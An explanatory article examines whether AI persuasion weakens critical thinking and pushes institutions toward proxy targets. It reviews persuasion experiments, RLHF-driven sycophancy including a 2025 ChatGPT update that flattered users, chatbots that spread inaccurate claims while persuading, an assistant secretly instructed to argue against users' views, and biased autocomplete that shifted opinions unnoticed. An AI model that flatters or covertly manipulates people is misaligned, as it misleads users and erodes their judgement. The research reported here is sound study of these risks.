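# Does AI persuasion weaken critical thinking and turn societies toward what machines optimise?

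## The claim and its separate steps

AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs or choices caused by contact with an artificial intelligence system. It can follow a debate with a chatbot, a request for advice, or a writing tool's suggestion for the next phrase. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write fluent answers. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts a change of belief as AI persuasion whether or not anybody intended it, since a chatbot can shift opinions that its designers never thought about.

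Some researchers fear that steady contact with persuasive AI weakens people's ability to judge for themselves, and that a dependent public will let its institutions drift towards whatever automated systems measure and reward. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, described "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" as societies delegate more decisions to AI. This fear combines several claims that need different evidence, and a planning dispute makes them easier to distinguish.

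### A resident, a chatbot and a council

Suppose a developer proposes 200 homes on a meadow at the edge of an English town. A resident who has no time to read the planning documents asks a chatbot whether she should object. It returns a list of reasons and a finished letter, which she sends. The council receives thousands of letters and uses a second AI system to sort them by topic and summarise them for its planning officers.

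Both halves of the story have a basis in fact. Smith's *AI could force us to re-imagine how public consultation in planning works* reports that residents increasingly use AI tools to write objections in bulk, though he works for a land promoter and so has a stake in such disputes. On the council's side, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* describes one consultation that drew over 9,500 responses, from professional documents to handwritten notes. The service worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, a language-model tool that summarises responses. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that analysis time fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in a trial on three live consultations.

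Five more authorities then tried the tool, and the UK housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%. But staff at Greenwich found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and officers at every authority still had to check its output. The 16-minute figure also leaves out the two to three weeks that some authorities spent redacting, formatting and repeating runs before they had usable results. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of respondents opted out of AI summarising, and officers analysed those comments by hand.

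### Five steps

The worry about persuasion and society needs all of the following to be true:

1. AI changes beliefs and choices. After reading the chatbot's answer, the resident opposes a scheme that she would otherwise have supported or ignored.
2. People accept AI output unchecked. She sends the letter without opening a planning document, so any error in the answer becomes hers.
3. Their skill or willingness to check declines. After two years of such letters she reads planning documents less well than before, or no longer thinks of reading them.
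4. These effects add up across a population. So many residents have changed in the same way that neighbours, local journalists and rival campaigners no longer catch the errors.
5. Institutions come to serve proxy objectives, measurable targets that stand in for what people actually want. The council judges its consultation by hours saved and comments processed, and those figures improve while its decisions get worse.

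Each step can be true while the next is false. The resident may change her mind after checking every claim. Failing to check one letter does no lasting damage to a skill. If only some residents lose judgement, the others can still correct them, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. A public with poorer judgement may still have auditors, courts and elections that hold a council to its purpose.

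The full claim is less likely to be true than any single step, because every step must hold. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the full claim has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Institutional drift can also happen without a decline in critical thinking, because officials can chase a target even when the public reads carefully. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, does not require anyone to become a worse thinker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up and cross society-wide thresholds "highly speculative", and notes that researchers lack methods to detect such effects.

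### Being persuaded and thinking worse

Critical thinking means checking claims and reasons before accepting them, which takes both skill and willingness. A person who tests a good argument and changes her mind has thought critically, and Burtell and Woodside point out that democratic elections depend on this kind of persuasion. Critical thinking can also weaken without any change of opinion. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Someone who already hates a policy and hears from a chatbot that she is right keeps the same opinion, but she may now examine it less than before. We therefore cannot tell from the size of an opinion change whether critical thinking went up or down.

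AI can also harm people without weakening their skills. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. In their example, a local development would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince someone that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might see the facts clearly and value the forest, but run short of time and let an AI draft a public comment that misstates her position, even though she could have written an accurate one herself. Sharma and colleagues stress that their concept concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so evidence of situational disempowerment is not evidence of mental decline.

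Saying that people "don't check" can describe three different conditions. The resident may not check tonight because she is tired and the deadline is midnight, though she knows how and would check if she had a free hour. She may have stopped wanting to check because the chatbot has been right so often that opening the documents seems pointless, though she would manage it if someone paid her. Or she may no longer be able to check, even when she looks for the flood assessment and tries hard to judge whether it supports the developer. This last condition is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had. Her teenage son, who has only ever asked the chatbot, may never acquire the skill.

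These conditions need different tests. An experiment in which people follow a wrong answer shows only that they did not check it on that occasion. To show that people have lost the willingness to check, researchers have to observe checking decline over time among people who can still do it when they have a reason. To show that people have lost the ability, researchers have to take the AI away, motivate them to try, and compare them with similar people who never used it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws part of this distinction by separating delegation that displaces practice from ceasing to do the reasoning needed to assess an output.

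### From control rooms to chatbots

The worry about lost skill is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated the routine work and left people to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both jobs. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may be a beginner again by the time they have to take over, when the process is already behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Monitoring is also hard to sustain. She cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also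 stop monitoring well once a system has worked acceptably for a long time.

Bainbridge had already distinguished failing to check from being unable to check. She also pointed out that the people who monitored the first automated plants were former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills. She did not think this loss of skill was inevitable, and one of her remedies was to have operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

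Later researchers named the separate parts. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to missed failures and biased decisions. A stricter definition of over-reliance, useful for experiments, is following a system's output when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation override other evidence. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Shaw and Nave's newer term "cognitive surrender" means adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny.

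In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it, and that people who learn a task with an agent may never build the skills to supervise that agent. This is a position paper that draws on studies of tasks ranging from essay writing to software development, so it gives reasons to expect the risk but does not measure its size.

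Floridi (2011) made a parallel argument about people's surroundings in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*. He observed that engineers had made machines useful largely by adapting the world to the machines' limited abilities. He called this "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope" for the space a robot can reach, and warned that people may have to adjust to such surroundings because nothing else works. A machine-optimised environment is a setting whose rules, records and incentives people have arranged so that automated systems score well, whether or not anyone is better off. In a mild case of enveloping from the PlanAI trials, MHCLG advises councils to write clear policy names and well-structured documents so that the tool tags comments accurately. Residents probably gain from clearer documents too, which is a reason not to treat every adaptation to a machine as a harm.

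Burtell and Woodside linked persuasion to control, arguing that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs would track those of the machines. People might then adopt beliefs that suit the few who run the systems, or that suit the systems' own incentives, such as beliefs that make people more predictable or profitable consumers. This mechanism differs from Bainbridge's, in which operators lose their skill without anyone trying to persuade them, because a persuaded citizen may have all her skills and still be wrong. Burtell and Woodside also listed reasons why AI might persuade less well than people, including its lack of a body and first-hand experience, and public distrust of new technology.

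### How approval shapes an assistant

The incentives of today's assistants come largely from training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that developers start with a model that only continues text and train it to imitate good responses until it answers instructions. People then compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts human preferences, and adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted approval. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also describes a variant that skips the reward model and learns directly from the comparisons. Developers also use programs to check whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right, and they generate training data from written specifications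 of good behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback still plays a central role.

Predicted approval is a proxy objective, and it can differ from what users need. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT whose training included an extra signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Trials with users had looked good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

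Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction, training at β = 1 raises agreement to 73%. Agreement falls to 27% if corrections earn the extra point instead. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake. Approval training therefore pushes towards flattery on a large minority of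 such prompts and towards correction on most of the rest.

### The comparison with older tools

Sceptics reply that people have always given mental tasks to outside aids and have often benefited. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, and the aid can be a list, a calculator or a chatbot. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the research, includes cases as simple as setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Writing things down leaves people with less to remember, and a calculator saves an accountant from doing arithmetic by hand. Sharma and colleagues, who take the risks of AI seriously, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and they do not consider that person less empowered.

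The sceptics' point also applies to accepting answers unchecked. Checking takes time, and if the chatbot is more reliable on planning law than the resident is, it is sensible for her to trust it on most questions. She still needs enough judgement to notice when an answer is wrong or doesn't fit what she cares about. Older tools are an imperfect guide here, because an accountant with a calculator still decides what to add up, whereas the resident may have let the chatbot decide what she should think about the meadow. The history of offloading shows that people can lose a skill without ending up worse off, but it cannot settle whether that holds when the skill is judgement.

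### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence comes from randomised trials. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 residents and randomly assign each one either to discuss the meadow with a chatbot that argues for the new homes or to chat with it about cooking. Random assignment tends to balance age, politics and temperament across the two groups, so if their opinions later differ by more than luck would produce, the chatbot caused the difference. Surveys that question each person only once don't balance the groups this way. If heavy AI users score lower on critical thinking, AI may have weakened their skills, or people with weaker skills may have turned to AI more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises the second possibility as an objection to one such survey.

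The persuasion effect is the change in attitude or action that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. If 46% of the cooking group support the homes and 52% of the meadow group do, the effect is six percentage points. The same result can be reported as a relative rise of 13%, which sounds larger. The figure is a net average, so six people in every hundred may have moved towards support, or twenty may have moved towards it and fourteen away. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about six points either way, so this trial could not quite rule out an effect of zero. With 5,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about two points.

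Tests of skill use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If, for example, people without AI average 12 out of 20 on a test of spotting bad arguments, regular users average 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5 in favour of the people without AI. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a d of 0.5, the groups overlap a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if the groups were equal. The value of d also depends on who takes the test, since the same two-point gap gives a d of 1 among people whose scores vary half as much.

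## Experiments on persuasion in conversation

The first of the five steps, that AI can change beliefs and choices, has the firmest evidence. In recent randomised trials, tens of thousands of people have talked with chatbots instructed to change their minds, and on average the chatbots succeeded. Most of the change fades within months, though, and it is unclear how many people would have such conversations if researchers didn't pay them. Some of the trials also bear on the second step, because researchers checked whether people noticed a chatbot's factual errors.

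### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a stance that the researchers had chosen from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper originally described 76,977 participants, but this was corrected in February 2026 to 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

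The persuasion effect in this study is the average shift on the 100-point scale, so a ten-point effect does not mean that ten in every hundred people changed sides.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, while a chat with the same model moved people by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones.

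Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg's team then tried to train for persuasion directly. Developers use reward models to predict approval, but the team built one to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn the chatbot produced at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about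 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies vary less, so the reward model had fewer distinct options to choose from.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their own experience). Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic instruction.

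Personalisation added very little, an average of 0.4 points on top of 8.5 without it. The models received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. These trials give little support to the popular worry that AI systems will study and exploit each person's weak points, since an argument that worked on one person tended to work on others too.

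### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates are usually harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* at the same time as the *Science* paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could change voters' views of candidates. They randomly assigned people to chat with a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, more than 5,800 people took part across the three countries, and another 500 discussed a local ballot measure in the US.

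In the US, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, which may explain why the US shifts were smaller. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on concealing that aim.

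Lin and colleagues compared their results with the effects of video adverts in earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so their figures are not comparable with the scale movements above. When the topic was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and a video by 5.9, but the video figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study because the video failed to play.

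The comparison gives the chatbots an advantage because people heard more of their arguments. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chats typically ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Comparing the formats this way is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend money, but it cannot show whether the AI's arguments were any better than the advocate's.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

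*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made the contest fairer by giving human persuaders the same medium and the same time as AI. Participants were randomly matched with an AI system or a person, without being told which, for a typed conversation about one of ten UK policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to use, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

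| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with a note of how much each conversation had changed the other person's view, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

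In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Coaching the debaters did not eliminate the AI's lead in persuasion, but when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could write in the time, and at human pace it was about as persuasive as a very good debater.

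The format suited the AI in other ways. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger. The experiment also removed advantages that a friend, a family doctor or a doorstep canvasser has.

### How many claims, and how many true ones

Both of Hackenburg's research teams attribute these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. In the *Science* study, strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the contest with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no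 longer detected a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

Thirteen averages are a small sample, and a persuader who makes more claims also writes more words and covers more of the listener's objections. Slowing the AI changed all three at once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but they did not randomly vary the number of claims while holding everything else fixed.

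Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They reused the *Science* study's instruction to supply facts and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to raise the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 to 11. When they used another model to rate the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no association with opinion change, while urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, had a strong one. That analysis was exploratory, and a chatbot may well suggest a phone call because the person already sounds convinced. Still, the instruction was randomised, and its failure with GPT-5 shows that filling a conversation with facts does not work for every model.

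Claim density matters for critical thinking because the extra claims are less reliable. In the *Science* study, an AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy dropped where persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training for persuasion lowered the accuracy of open models by about two percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who started out opposed, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

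The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of the volume of claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. In principle, a developer could therefore reduce the errors without losing much persuasive power, and propaganda could still be effective after a fact-checker had removed every false claim. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

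Errors may also favour one side. In the US part of Lin and colleagues' election study, the chatbot arguing for Trump made more inaccurate statements than the one arguing for Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, warned of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI changes behaviour. The study asked people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

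In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 people and a new set of strategies, the average rise was 19.7 points. The most effective strategy, which let the model freely combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

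The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With so few conditions, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

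This makes signatures harder to interpret. Someone who has long wanted voting reform and signs a petition after a seven-minute chat may have been nudged into acting on a considered view, or may have signed something she would have rejected on a second reading, and the petition count is the same either way. A council that receives thousands of AI-assisted objections has a similar problem, because many may come from residents who already opposed the scheme and whom the chatbot only helped to object.

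Donations followed a similar pattern. In the contest with the canvassing firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The stakes were low, and people may be more careful about agreeing to a monthly direct debit than about giving away a bonus they received minutes earlier.

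### How long the effects last

Part of the change lasts at least a few weeks. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. In September 2026, after a median of ten months, the researchers asked participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 people answered. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

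The effect on giving did not last even that long. After about four and a half months, the participants in the charity experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The researchers used the same statistical models as before, but they had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not published their analysis plan in advance.

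This decay is less reassuring when people act soon after the conversation. A voter who talks to a chatbot in February has mostly returned to her earlier opinion by December, but one who talks to it on the eve of an election votes while the effect is near its peak. The resident who opposed the new homes sent her letter the same evening, and the council will count it whatever she thinks ten months later. These trials also did not test repeated conversations, so it is unclear whether someone who discusses the same subject with a chatbot every week would keep renewing the effect or become bored with it.

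### Did persuasion make people less critical?

The most troubling result for critical thinking is that participants seemed poor at spotting errors. After each conversation in the contest with human experts, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with opinion change. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken such correlations somewhat, but probably not enough to hide a strong ability to spot errors.

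So people did not filter out falsehoods, at least in that setting, which gave them little reason to try. They earned about £12 an hour whether or not they checked anything, the conversation closed after four minutes of inactivity, and being right or wrong had no consequences for them. Even a sharp thinker may not catch a plausible false statistic about housing without looking it up. The researchers did not test whether the conversations left anyone less able or less willing to check claims.

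It is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a lot of facts. If four out of five claims are broadly accurate and most are new to the listener, it would be stranger not to change one's mind at all. Facts also changed attitudes more than storytelling or moral reframing did, which suggests that the chatbots engaged people's reasoning to some extent. The same technique can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and few people would call that a loss of judgement.

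This defence runs into difficulty when the chatbot chooses which facts to present. Suppose the resident thinks the new homes are equally likely to be good or bad for the town. A chatbot then gives her 30 facts in their favour, each 1.1 times as likely to turn up if the homes are good as if they are bad. If she treats the facts as independent evidence, her odds rise by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17, and she becomes about 95% confident that the homes would be good. But if the chatbot could have found 30 equally weighty facts against the homes, she learns almost nothing from its finding 30 in favour. She should still learn from the individual facts, but their number should not sway her.

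The people in the trials do seem to have responded to the number. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbots argued against whatever each participant already believed. After allowing for changes in a comparison group, GPT-5 moved 21% of those who opposed a policy to support it, and 12% of those who supported a policy away from it. The direction people moved therefore depended on which side the chatbot took. These shifts could be a good sign, since teachers of critical thinking recommend hearing the best case against one's own view, and people on both sides may have held their opinions too firmly. But a real campaign would send everyone arguments for the same side.

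Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster than opinions they have worked through. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's long, instant replies left people less time to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people had stopped using their judgement, because the human effect had shrunk so far that its remaining share is very uncertain.

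The evidence is consistent with people reasoning about what they hear but neglecting to ask how someone selected it. Advocates and advertisers relied on this weakness in critical thinking long before chatbots, but AI can now produce 37 claims in 15 minutes for any side that uses it.

### Who would have the conversation?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Ben Tappin, who study political communication and persuasion, have questioned how much of this matters outside a survey. Few people will spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot unless somebody pays them. Tappin, who helped to run several of the trials above, doesn't dismiss their results, but argues that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that wins over 10% of the people it talks to, but reaches only 1% of voters, shifts the vote by 0.1 percentage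 points. An advert that wins over 0.5% of viewers and reaches 60% of voters shifts it by 0.3 points.

Researchers at Yale estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people into the chat, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. On those figures, a campaign would persuade more voters per dollar with AI. But it could not easily spend much that way, because finding many people willing to chat is harder than buying television slots and leaflets in bulk.

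An AI company might avoid the problem by persuading the users it already has. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in the field. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and image tools and paid US voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive chat on the topic.

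Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even the people who did see it mentioned moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, and were no more persuaded. The persuasion was also much weaker than a proper argument,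 with a median of 54 words added to a chat about something else.

Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its assistant push harder would risk losing customers and attracting auditors. Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and by paying people to chat, but they only instructed the model to persuade, when they could have trained it to do so.

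Those who still worry reply that people already consult chatbots by choice, without being lured into a conversation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up nearly 6%. These shares are small, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. If 100 million people each had ten conversations a week, 0.5% would be five million conversations about elections. Some campaigns also reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Writing tools that suggest slanted phrases can also influence people without a political conversation.

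Most of those five million conversations would be with assistants not instructed to persuade anyone, so the effects measured in the trials cannot simply be multiplied by the number of users. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. That is a good reason to expect small effects on a presidential vote, but it applies less well to the meadow case, where the resident had no settled opinion, had not read the documents, and started the conversation herself to ask whether she should object.

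## Experiments on writing suggestions and flattery

The chatbots in those trials argued openly, so people could recognise the attempt to change their minds. AI can also influence people without appearing to argue, as when an autocomplete tool suggests the next few words of a sentence or a flattering assistant tells a user she was right. In randomised experiments, both kinds of tool changed the opinions people reported afterwards, and most participants saw nothing wrong with the help they received.

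### Autocomplete with a planted bias

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Through hidden instructions, the researchers had the model argue in favour of social media with one group and against it with another. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted towards the position the model argued for.

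Several of the same researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, while another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that always favoured testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and people could add it to their essay by pressing the tab key. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

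On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The average would be the same if almost half of them had moved one step toward that position. The shift equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which is similar to the effect of a persuasive chat, though the topics and questions differ too much for a close comparison.

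For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance to see whether individuals changed their minds. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Writers again moved towards the AI's position, and the control group did not move.

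Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They were not necessarily careless, since each suggestion may be a fair point even though the selection is biased, as in the persuasion trials.

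### Do people come to believe what they write?

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues suspect that the suggestions change what people write, and that people then adjust their opinions to match. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. In cognitive dissonance, a writer is uncomfortable at having written something she doesn't believe, so she adjusts the opinion she reports. In self-perception, she infers what she thinks partly from what she has just written. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's points to mind, and she still remembers them when she answers the survey. Dissonance might change little more than her survey answer, whereas biased scanning would change which reasons she considers when she forms an opinion.

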